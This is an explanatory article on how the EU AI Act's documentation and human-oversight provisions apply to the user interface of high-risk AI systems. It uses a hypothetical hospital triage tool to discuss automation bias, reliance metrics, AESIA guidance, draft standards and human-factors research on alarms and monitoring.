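# Documenting the user interface of AI systems for deployers, and how its design affects safe use

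## Deployers, operators and what counts as correct reliance

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, and sets the strictest requirements among permitted uses for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and health care. The requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

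Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires this documentation to include "a basic description of the user-interface provided to the deployer". The Act does not define a user interface or give an example of a basic description, so the provider has to decide what to record about the interface.

That decision matters for safety because many of these systems produce a score, a label or a warning, and a person then chooses whether to act on it. A person who notices a wrong output can usually stop the error before it reaches, for example, a patient or a job applicant. The system's accuracy figure covers only its outputs, not the chance that the person will catch a wrong one. That chance depends partly on what the person can see and do at the screen, and a useful description of the interface would let an outsider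 judge it.

### The organisation and the person at the screen

For example, a hospital might buy a triage tool for its emergency department. The tool reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs, labels the patient "urgent" or "can wait", and sounds an alert if someone in the waiting room gets worse. The company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the tool under its own authority, is the deployer. The triage nurse who reads the label and decides who goes in first is the operator. The patient is the affected person.

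Only "provider" and "deployer" carry their legal meaning here. "Operator" means the person at the controls, as it does in human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Article 3 in the European Commission's edition of the Act defines "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and other parties in the supply chain. The German version adds to the confusion by calling the deployer *Betreiber*, which means operator, as Yesiltuna (2026) notes in a comparison of the language versions.

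The Commission's original proposal used "user" where the law now uses "deployer". Yesiltuna traces the change to the European Parliament, where one argument for it was that "user" would clash with other EU laws. Some proposals in the Parliament's committees would have added definitions of "end user" and "affected person", but Article 3 contains neither. The law therefore refers, slightly oddly, to a *user* interface provided to a *deployer*.

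A deployer can be one professional, such as a doctor in private practice, but it is usually an organisation, and the people who look at the screen work for it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are non-binding and concern banned uses, but they interpret the same definition of "deployer". They equate "authority" over a system with responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. Employees who work within the organisation's procedures and under its control are not deployers, and the organisation remains the deployer when it brings in contractors. A nurse employed by an organisation is therefore not the deployer, even if the nurse handles every label the tool produces.

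The Act does connect the two. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets those people understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it. An interface description that covered the hospital's administration pages but skipped the triage screen might satisfy a literal reading of Annex IV, but it would omit the part of the interface where reliance happens.

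Patients never see that screen, but it can affect their care. The Act's *Recital 13*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital must tell patients that the tool plays a part in decisions about them. A patient seriously harmed by such a decision also has the right to ask the hospital to explain the tool's role in it, according to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR. The hospital can hardly answer without knowing which label the nurse saw and whether the nurse followed it.

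### The parts of an interface

For questions of reliance, a user interface is everything through which the operator receives outputs and controls the system, including what a screenshot doesn't show.

| Part | What it covers | In the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data the operator enters or can check | Symptoms that the nurse types in, readings from a monitor |
| Output format | Label, score, ranking or text | "Urgent" or "can wait" |
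| Confidence | Any sign of how certain the output is | A percentage beside the label |
| Explanation | Reasons on display for the output | The readings that weighed most |
| Alerts | Signals that interrupt other work | A sound when a waiting patient gets worse |
| Defaults | What happens if the operator does nothing | The label takes effect after 60 seconds |
| Override | The means of rejecting or changing an output | A button that changes the label |
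| Stop | The means of halting the system | A switch back to manual triage |
| Record | What the system stores about output and response | Label, nurse's choice, time |

Article 14 explicitly covers some of these, including override and a "stop" button or similar procedure. It does not mention confidence displays or defaults.

Defaults are easy to leave out of a description because they may not be visible. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two arrangements that can look similar on screen. An approval requirement is a "gate", where nothing happens until the human acts, while a veto window is a "switch", where the output takes effect unless the human steps in. If the triage nurse must press a button to confirm each label, a distracted nurse holds up the queue. If the label takes effect after 60 seconds, a distracted nurse accepts it by default, and the log may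 show that the nurse accepted a label nobody read.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows authorities and notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess some systems before sale) that the system complies with the law. Article 13 requires instructions for use, which go to the deployer and must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and the measures for human oversight.

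### Four outcomes and two kinds of automation bias

An output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Output wrong | Over-reliance | Corrective override |

Most measures of reliance are ways of counting these cells:

- Appropriate reliance is the share of all cases that end in correct acceptance or corrective override.
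- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the operator overrides.
- The override rate is the share of all outputs that the operator overrides, rightly or not.
- Discrimination is how well the operator tells right outputs from wrong ones. A simple version subtracts the acceptance rate for wrong outputs from the acceptance rate for right ones. Someone who accepts both at the same rate scores zero.

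Overriding a wrong output is certain to correct it only when there are two possible labels. A nurse choosing among five levels of urgency can reject a wrong level and pick another wrong one.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without enough checking. It is one of several causes of over-reliance; an operator may also accept a wrong output after a careful check that found nothing. The bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output, as when a nurse sends a grey and sweating patient to the back of the queue because the system's label is "can wait". In an error of omission, the operator misses something the system failed to flag, as when no alert sounds and the nurse does not check the patient.

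Omissions are harder to count because a log of alerts doesn't include the ones that should have sounded but didn't. To include these errors in the table above, an evaluator has to treat silence as an output equivalent to "nothing wrong here" and find out from another source what happened to the patients for whom no alert sounded.

### One score, two very different operators

Suppose the tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two operators work through the same 100.

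| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Right outputs overridden | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 2 | 14 |
| **Appropriate reliance** | **74%** | **74%** |
| Override rate | 10% | 34% |
| Acceptance rate, right outputs | 90% | 75% |
| Acceptance rate, wrong outputs | 90% | 30% |
| **Discrimination** | **0 points** | **45 points** |

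Operators A and B both score 74 on appropriate reliance, but A catches 2 of the 20 errors and B catches 14. A accepts 90% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones, as we would expect from someone who overrode a tenth of outputs at random without reading them. An operator who accepted everything would score 80, more than either, so a hospital that managed its nurses by this score would give them an incentive to stop checking.

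B accepts fewer of the system's errors than A (6 against 18) but makes more needless overrides (20 against 8). Which operator does better depends on what an override does. If it sends the patient to a doctor for a second look, and an accepted error is *k* times as harmful as a needless override, A's total harm is 18*k* + 8 and B's is 6*k* + 20. The two are equal at *k* = 1, and B does better at any higher value. In triage, *k* is presumably well above 1, because a needless override takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. If an override instead flips the label, both operators end up with 26 wrong decisions, and the harm depends on how many of each operator's 26 left an urgent patient waiting. A deployer cannot determine this from the reliance figures, or from an interface description that mentions an override button without stating what it does.

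A change to the screen can also change acceptance without changing discrimination. Suppose a new warning banner makes A more reluctant to accept any output, so that A now accepts 60% of the right outputs (48) and 60% of the wrong ones (12). Over-reliance has fallen from 90% to 60%, but A is no better at spotting errors, and appropriate reliance has dropped from 74 to 56. Anyone who evaluates an interface therefore needs to report acceptance and discrimination separately, most simply by publishing all four counts.

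### How studies measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases, screened 729 results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They excluded studies that measured only trust or agreement. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, and people's behaviour may not match it. For example, a nurse may distrust a tool and still have to use it.

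Even in this selected group, the measures vary considerably. Sixteen studies report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance and 8 report under-reliance. Eight report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether the AI was right. According to the review's listing, five of the 13 studies that report over-reliance do not report under-reliance. An over-reliance figure alone could not distinguish the banner that made A reluctant to accept the AI's answers from one that made A better at judging when they were right.

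Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three groups by how they define reliance. Ten take the "traditional" view and compare the final decision with the correctness of the advice, much as in the four-outcome table. Ten take an "appropriateness" view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this view, the operator must decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and only cases in which the operator and AI initially disagree count. Two take a "dominance" view and assess whether the technology's influence made the decision better or worse.

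The same event can be classified differently on different views. Suppose the nurse first thinks a patient can wait, the tool correctly gives "urgent", and the nurse switches. This is appropriate reliance on the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view, even though the nurse accepted correct advice. If the nurse and the tool independently make the same mistake and the nurse sticks with it, that is over-reliance on the traditional view, but the appropriateness view leaves this case out.

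Schemmer and colleagues leave this case out because the tool did not cause a mistake the nurse would have made anyway, and a coincidence of errors is poor evidence of reliance. That seems right for a researcher who wants to isolate the influence of advice, but it is less satisfactory for someone judging safety, since the patient waits just as long and the screen did not help the nurse notice the mistake.

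The choice greatly changes the numbers. Suppose Operator A had written down a first answer each time, in a task with two possible labels. On the 20 wrong outputs, A had independently made the same mistake in 12 and had the right answer in 8, but switched to the system's answer in 6 of those 8. On the 80 right outputs, A had at first disagreed in 24 and switched to the system's answer in 16 of those. A still accepted 72 right outputs and 18 wrong ones in total.

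| Measure | Calculation | Operator A |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, traditional view | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Over-reliance, formula in the review's appendix | Right first answers changed to wrong ÷ all first disagreements | 6 of 32, or 19% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right output ÷ cases where A was wrong at first and the AI right | 16 of 24, or 67% |
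| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where A was right at first and the AI wrong | 2 of 8, or 25% |

Two papers could report over-reliance of 19% and 90% for the same operator on the same day.

Every row except the traditional one requires a recorded first answer. Twenty of the 22 studies collected one in at least some of their experiments. In a working emergency department, the label may well appear as soon as the nurse opens the file. The hospital would then have no first answer to store and could compute only the traditional figures from its logs. Asking nurses for a first answer would fill the gap but also change the interface under study. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system or through it, and the order of events on the screen could plausibly affect which of these a nurse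 does.

The participants are another reason to be careful about applying these results to a hospital. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on novices, mostly crowd-workers recruited online, and seven simulated the AI. Most tasks were classifications with a known right answer, so the results fit a system that assigns triage labels better than one that writes free text. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which the tested interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Some of that disagreement probably reflects real differences between designs and tasks. Some may come from how the studies measured appropriate reliance, but the tally alone doesn't show how much.

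## What the EU AI Act and its standards ask for

The EU AI Act does not require providers to report any of these reliance figures by name. Its interface requirements are spread across one annex and several articles, and they vary in detail and intended reader. In Annex IV, the term "user-interface" appears only in one short phrase, printed twice, which leaves out most of what the Act requires about the screen.

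### The interface in Annex IV

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation under nine headings. The first, the general description of the system, includes the interface description. Several other points in the European Commission's edition of the annex also relate to what the operator sees and does.

| Point | What the provider must include | In the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
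| 1(g) | A basic description of the interface | The patient list, the label, the buttons |
| 1(h) | Instructions for use, with the same basic description "where applicable" | The manual the hospital receives |
| 2(b) | Key design choices and the reasons for them; the expected output and its quality | Why there are two labels and not five |
| 2(e) | An assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical help with interpreting outputs | Whether nurses need to see the readings behind a label |
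| 2(g) | Testing procedures, metrics, and signed and dated test reports | Results of any trial in which nurses used the screen |
| 3 | Detailed information on monitoring and control, including oversight measures and foreseeable unintended outcomes | How the override works, and what happens when the nurse is busy |
| 6 | Relevant changes during the system's life | A new warning banner or a longer time limit |

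The word "basic" appears nowhere else in the annex, while "detailed" appears six times, including in the opening words of points 2 and 3. The drafters presumably meant the interface description to be short, and a few paragraphs with a labelled screenshot might well satisfy 1(g). The detail about oversight belongs under 2(e) and 3. If the triage tool's label takes effect after 60 seconds without a response, the provider would most clearly have to disclose that under those two points.

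Points 2(e) and 3 overlap. Under 2(e) the provider assesses which measures the system needs, and under 3 it also has to describe the technical measures it put in place. A reader of the file can find gaps by comparing the two, for example if the assessment concludes that nurses need to see the readings behind a label but the released screen hides those readings behind two menus.

Point 2(g) applies to more than the model, because it covers metrics for accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" in the part of the Act that includes Article 14. A provider that measures how well people oversee its system should therefore report the results there. The annex doesn't specify a metric or explicitly require a test with operators, so a provider could report appropriate reliance of 74% without revealing whether its test nurses behaved like Operator A, who caught 2 of 20 errors,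 or Operator B, who caught 14.

### How the same phrase came to appear twice

Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's version of December 2022 required a description of the interface, according to the side-by-side comparison in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023). Both required instructions for the user "and, where applicable installation instructions".

In June 2023, the European Parliament's amendment 746 introduced "the description of the deployer interface" as a separate point. Amendment 747 revised the neighbouring point on instructions, tying them to Article 13 and to the stop function in Article 14(4)(e). The interface description appeared only in the separate point. By May 2024, the text awaiting final adoption, PE-CONS 24/24, included it in both points.

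The repetition therefore appeared at some point between those two texts. The point on instructions used to end with installation instructions, "where applicable". The final Act replaces these with the interface description and keeps "where applicable". Judging only from the wording, this looks like an editing accident in which someone merged two versions of the list and left the repetition in.

Parliament's "description" also became a "basic description" along the way, which lowers the level of detail that an authority can expect.

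The repetition probably has no legal effect of its own. Annex IV governs only the contents of the technical documentation. Article 13 governs what the deployer receives, and its list of contents does not include an interface description. The argument for a legal effect is that EU courts tend to prefer a reading that gives each provision some purpose. On such a reading, point (g) could put the description in the file for authorities, while (h) ensures that the deployer also receives a copy with the instructions. But this would give a deployer, such as a hospital, a right to the description because of a repeated phrase in an annex about a different document, which would be odd.

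The words "where applicable" also add little, because the opening of the annex already limits every item to what is "applicable to the relevant AI system", which accounts for systems sold without a screen. A cautious provider can satisfy both readings by writing one description and including it in both documents.

### Who reads which document

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Article 18 requires the provider to keep it available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on sale. Its readers are those authorities and, for some systems, a notified body.

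For many systems, no outsider reads the file before sale. Annex III covers uses such as hiring and emergency triage, but only its biometric systems currently involve a notified body, according to recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Providers of the other systems check their own files. The triage tool could be an exception if it also counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, because under the amended Article 43 the provider must then follow the procedure for medical devices.

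The first outsider to read the triage tool's interface description may therefore be an investigator, several years and many software updates after the screen was designed. The investigator needs to know what the nurse saw on a particular night. A description of the current version won't help much with that, so the provider needs to have kept the earlier ones.

The July 2026 amendment also gives some others access to the documentation. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain it through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale. A company that takes over a system and becomes its new provider can get enough of the documentation from the original provider to assess compliance, but a hospital that remains a deployer has no comparable right.

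A deployer, such as a hospital, receives instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures, including technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

Much of what the hospital must do under Article 26 depends on those instructions. It must use and monitor the system according to them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to suitable people, but remains free to organise its own staff. If the instructions explain the override button but not the 60-second default, the hospital could put one nurse on the desk on a busy night and still follow every instruction, while labels that nobody had read took effect.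 The provider's file might describe the default, but the hospital would have no right to see the file.

Article 11 already allowed small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, to provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. In July 2026 the European Union extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise. The Commission must establish a simplified form, which firms choosing this option must use and notified bodies must accept. The space on that form may determine how much detail these firms give in the "basic" description of the user interface.

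The amendment left Annex IV unchanged, including the repeated phrase. The Commission can amend the annex without a new law when technical progress makes it necessary, so it could in principle specify what an interface description should contain.

### What Article 14 requires of the screen

Article 14(1) is the Act's most direct requirement on interface design. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

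Under Article 14(3), the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The triage tool's override button is built in. The hospital would have to carry out a rule that a second nurse reviews every "can wait" label after midnight, and would need to learn about that rule from the instructions.

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do and qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate" (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

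| Point | What the operator must be able to do | What the triage screen might need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect anomalies | A notice that a patient's monitor has disconnected |
| (b) | Remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on outputs | A reminder, or practice cases in training |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A statement of how long "can wait" means |
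| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to change a label before and after it takes effect |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A switch to manual triage that preserves the queue |

Point (e) requires that the system stop in a safe state, so a stop button alone is not enough. If the triage tool simply shut down, the nurse might lose the order of the queue while patients were still waiting. A safe state for this tool probably means a readable list of patients, with their last measurements and arrival times, from which the nurse can carry on by hand. An interface description that records only that there is a stop button leaves out what the nurse will have to work from after pressing it.

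Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. A deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The exception is for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. The article does not describe the screen, but an authority checking such a system would want to know whether the second person can see the first person's answer, because that could influence the second check.

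### Awareness of automation bias, or design against it

Point (b) concerns a state of mind, while the other points concern information the operator can use or actions the operator can take. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object to this approach, questioning whether the Act should merely require awareness of automation bias when it could regulate the risk of the bias directly.

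Their objection is reasonable, because a tired nurse can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong label. A provider could add "Do not rely automatically on this system" to the login screen and argue that it had complied with (b), even though the warning would not help anyone tell a right label from a wrong one.

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness on the provider, although the deployer's working conditions can contribute to the bias as well. They argue that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes, and they see problems in enforcing an awareness requirement. For example, if an authority found that a nurse had accepted ten wrong labels, it would still have to work out whether the nurse was unaware of the bias or knew about it but had no time to check.

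Article 14(1) requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it expressly mentions interface tools. If a screen leads most trained operators to approve wrong outputs, it is hard to call the oversight effective, however many warnings they have read. Paragraph 2 adds that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include uses that result from foreseeable human behaviour. Over-reliance is readily foreseeable, since paragraph 4 names it.

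On this reading, (b) is one part of a wider duty to design for oversight, and a provider cannot meet the whole duty with a warning. This seems the better reading, but a provider could argue that fulfilling (a) to (e) amounts to effective oversight, because paragraph 4 begins by stating that it implements the paragraphs before it. Even if an authority rejected that argument, it would have to decide how many missed errors are too many, because the Act sets no threshold for "effectively".

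The reply therefore answers the claim that the Act requires only awareness, but not the worry about enforcement. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, warned in its September 2025 *TechDispatch* on human oversight that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic.

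Training may also contribute less to safe use than it once did. Article 4 previously required providers and deployers to work towards a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 it has required them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 is unchanged and still requires the hospital to assign oversight to trained and competent people. But the change to Article 4 makes it harder to treat general AI training as a substitute for a well-designed screen.

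### AESIA's checklist for the interface description

Spain's AI supervision agency has published the most concrete official list of what an interface description might contain. The list is in its guide to technical documentation (AESIA, 2025), which goes through Annex IV of the Act point by point. The guide was written for Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out compliance with the Act, and is not legally binding.

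AESIA takes points 1(g) and 1(h) together and puts the description in the instructions for use. If the system has a user interface, AESIA recommends adding the following.

| Item | What to describe | A possible entry for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elements and functions | How people interact with the system, what the parts of the interface are and what they do | The label appears beside the patient's name; "Change" replaces it |
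| User roles | Where applicable, how to manage roles or levels and how each acts on the system | Nurses can change labels; only the shift leader can switch the tool off |
| Intended purpose | How the elements relate to the system's purpose, with a clear interpretation of the information | The label sets the order of the queue and is not a diagnosis |
| Languages | The number of languages in the interface, and the number the system can operate with | Interface in two languages; typed symptoms in one |
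| Accessibility | The level of accessibility, if the provider has implemented any | Every colour also has a text label |
| Information from the interface | In detail, how to get from the interface itself what is needed to use the system properly | Selecting the label opens the readings behind it |

The item on languages can expose a hazard. If the buttons are in Spanish and Catalan but the model can process symptoms only in Spanish, a nurse who types in Catalan may get a confident label based on text the model handled badly. AESIA asks only how many languages there are. A provider that gives the number for both the interface and the model at least reveals the mismatch, but naming the languages would be more useful.

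The accessibility item calls for disclosure but sets no minimum. The last item is the most demanding because the provider must work out how an operator would resolve a doubt without leaving the screen.

AESIA's wider list for the instructions covers some of what the interface items omit. It includes guidance and examples for interpreting results, an explanation of how to override a decision or intervene, and help with reading the system's event records. The agency adds that because the deployer is an institution, the instructions need to work for everyone from the person responsible for the deployment to the person at the screen. In a hospital, for example, the IT manager and the triage nurse will need different parts of the instructions.

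Neither list mentions confidence displays, alert sounds or defaults, although the guide elsewhere gives an audible alarm as an example of how a system might interact with hardware. Because the lists omit defaults, a provider could truthfully complete every row of the table for the triage tool without revealing that a label takes effect after 60 seconds. Several of the entries above make it sound as if the nurse decides every case. The checklist is a sensible starting point for a manual, but a provider that wants outsiders to be able to judge how much operators rely on the system would have to add what happens when the operator does nothing.

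AESIA illustrates its advice with an invented system that grants public aid. The provider puts the end users' instructions on a wiki, involves its user-experience department, and adds a guided installation process and videos explaining the interface. The example covers how to present the instructions more than what they should contain. Videos also go out of date when the interface changes, and AESIA elsewhere recommends that documentation match the version of the system it describes.

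The guide's current revision dates from December 2025 and quotes Article 11 as it stood before the July 2026 amendment. AESIA planned to update the guide after that amendment. The interface items remain usable because Annex IV did not change.

### The draft standard on human oversight

More authoritative detail should eventually come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has its system presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. These standards are voluntary, but the presumption gives providers a reason to use them.

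The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. The edition from DIN, the German standards body, is titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and has a public contents list. Its clause titles show which subjects the draft covers but not how demanding its requirements are.

Several clause titles concern matters that Article 14 leaves implicit, including "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For the triage tool, these titles at least raise the right subjects: how fast a nurse can respond, and what happens when five alerts sound together.

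The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The triage tool could use all three, since a nurse might watch the queue, respond to alerts, and review a sample of the night's labels the next morning. Another group of clauses covers measures that the deployer carries out, including limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after other measures.

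The draft standard has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause matters for Laux and Ruschemeier's objection because the Act's wording on automation bias covers only awareness. If the final standard requires a meaningful test, it would give authorities some of the evidence that Article 14 does not specify. The clause's title alone doesn't show whether the test involves real operators or what result would count as a failure. Both clauses and the one after them begin on page 21, so the draft covers automation bias in less than a page.

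The draft has separate clauses for "disregard", "override" and "reverse", the three verbs in Article 14(4)(d), and another for the transition to a safe state. In ordinary usage, a nurse disregards a label by deciding without it, overrides it by replacing it with another, and reverses it by undoing its effect after the queue has moved. An interface might support one of these actions and not the others. If a label takes effect by default after 60 seconds, a nurse who returns after two minutes needs a way to reverse it, because an override button that works only before the deadline will not help.

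The word "interface" appears in only one clause title, in the part on remote biometric identification. The final chapter, on documentation, has separate clauses for the instructions for use and the technical documentation, which the Act also separates by reader. The titles do not show whether either clause defines a basic description of the interface.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. The standard can give a presumption of conformity only after the standards bodies settle the comments and approve a final text, and the Commission cites that text in the Official Journal. ISO and IEC have a separate project, ISO/IEC 42105, for guidance on human oversight. It may help designers, but an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

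Providers have more to write until a harmonised standard is available. Point 7 of Annex IV requires them to list the harmonised standards they have applied or, if they have applied none, to describe in detail the solutions they adopted to meet the requirements. A company that sold the triage tool without applying such a standard would therefore have to explain how the screen satisfies Article 14, and the "basic" description under point 1(g) would not be enough.

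The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the articles on documentation, instructions and oversight. The July 2026 amendment extended the guidelines to deployers' duties under Article 26.

### When the requirements apply

Late standards were one of the reasons that the European Union gave for postponing the requirements. They now apply from these dates:

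- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or emergency triage.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their connection to a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device.

A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both groups. The amendment specifies which assessment procedure such a system follows, but the article on dates has no rule for which date applies, so it is safer to assume the earlier one.

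Some products may end up with different duties. By August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where providers of Annex I products can follow parts of their sector's law instead of parts of Articles 9 to 15, provided the protection is at least equivalent. Those articles cover technical documentation, instructions and oversight, among other things. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

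Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

The amendment does not specify whether a change to the user interface counts as a significant change in design. Suppose the triage tool originally required a nurse to confirm every label, and an update in 2029 lets labels take effect after 60 seconds without confirmation. The model and its accuracy are unchanged, and the provider might log the update as a convenience feature. But the update has replaced a gate with a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms, and the tool can now send a patient to the back of the queue before a nurse has checked the label. On any reading that takes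 Article 14 seriously, this update ought to count as a significant change.

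## Human-factors theory of displays, alarms and controls

The case against that update depends on the prediction that nurses will catch fewer wrong labels if the labels take effect without their involvement. Human-factors researchers made similar predictions decades before the AI Act, mostly about pilots and industrial control-room staff. A provider could test most of these predictions on its own screen.

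### Why people monitor reliable automation badly

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described problems that arise when people supervise machines. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator is also left with the tasks the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

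Part of the problem is attention. Citing older studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A long run of good performance makes the monitoring worse. An alarm can detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Users could easily press a "confirm" button on the triage screen without taking in what they are confirming.

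Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over because an alarm has sounded doesn't have that understanding, and may also be out of practice just when the situation is unusual. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A triage tool doesn't do this if it reuses the last reading without warning when a patient's monitor disconnects, because the label will look as normal as any other.

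A provider could test this account by showing nurses the same wrong label after 50 correct ones and after 500. If the account is right, nurses will miss the wrong label more often after 500.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more weight on competition for attention. They argue that complacency arises when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one. If so, a nurse who only watches labels should catch most of the errors, but miss more of them while also answering the phone.

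Experiments reviewed in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) fit that prediction. People whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, while people with other tasks did worse when the automation was highly reliable. Researchers later found the same result with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Boredom alone can't explain this, so the attention account looks like the better guide for a busy emergency department. Bainbridge's half-hour limit matters more for someone who spends all night watching a screen where little happens.

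According to a summary of Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are susceptible too, and simple practice or training does not remove the problem. Changing the task may help more. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, handing a monitoring task back to participants for 10 minutes made them substantially better at detecting failures later.

### Types and levels of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers describe automation by the stage of work it takes over and by how much it does at that stage. The triage tool could do a little or a lot of the work at each stage.

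| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows every reading | Shows only the readings it selects |
| Analysing information | Plots the trend | Gives one risk score |
| Choosing a decision | Lists possible labels | Picks a label |
| Carrying it out | Waits for the nurse to confirm | Moves the patient after 60 seconds |

On their ten-level scale, a system that acts only with a person's approval is one level below one that gives the person a limited time to veto. The first corresponds to Baum and Laux's gate, and the second to their switch.

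Lee and See suggest that the stage matters because an operator can watch a system gather information without relying on it, and can compare its selection with the raw data. But the operator can see how well a system carries out actions only by letting it act. It follows that nurses should recover more often from a badly chosen set of readings than from a wrong label, and more often from a wrong label that waits for confirmation than from one that takes effect automatically.

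Such theories have a mixed record outside the laboratory. In a reply to David Kaber's commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The table is still useful for writing an interface description, because a provider that fills in all four rows has to disclose the 60-second default. It is less useful for predicting how many errors nurses will miss.

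### Misuse, disuse and the arithmetic of alarms

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. Disuse includes ignoring a whole system or switching it off, as well as under-relying on a single output. They also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

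They linked monitoring failures to workload, to the automation's reliability and to how noticeable its status indicators are. A more conspicuous sign that the triage tool has lost a patient's data should therefore reduce misuse. They found that the common cause of disuse is false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the condition is.

Suppose 10,000 patients visit the emergency department and 100 of them have a dangerous condition. The tool's alert fires for 90 of those 100 and for 5% of the other 9,900.

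| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The provider could truthfully advertise an alert that catches 90% of cases and stays silent for 95% of patients without the condition. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the condition, the nurse sees 585 alerts, of which 90, or 15%, are true. A nurse with perfect judgement would override the other 85%, so a high override rate in a hospital's logs is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

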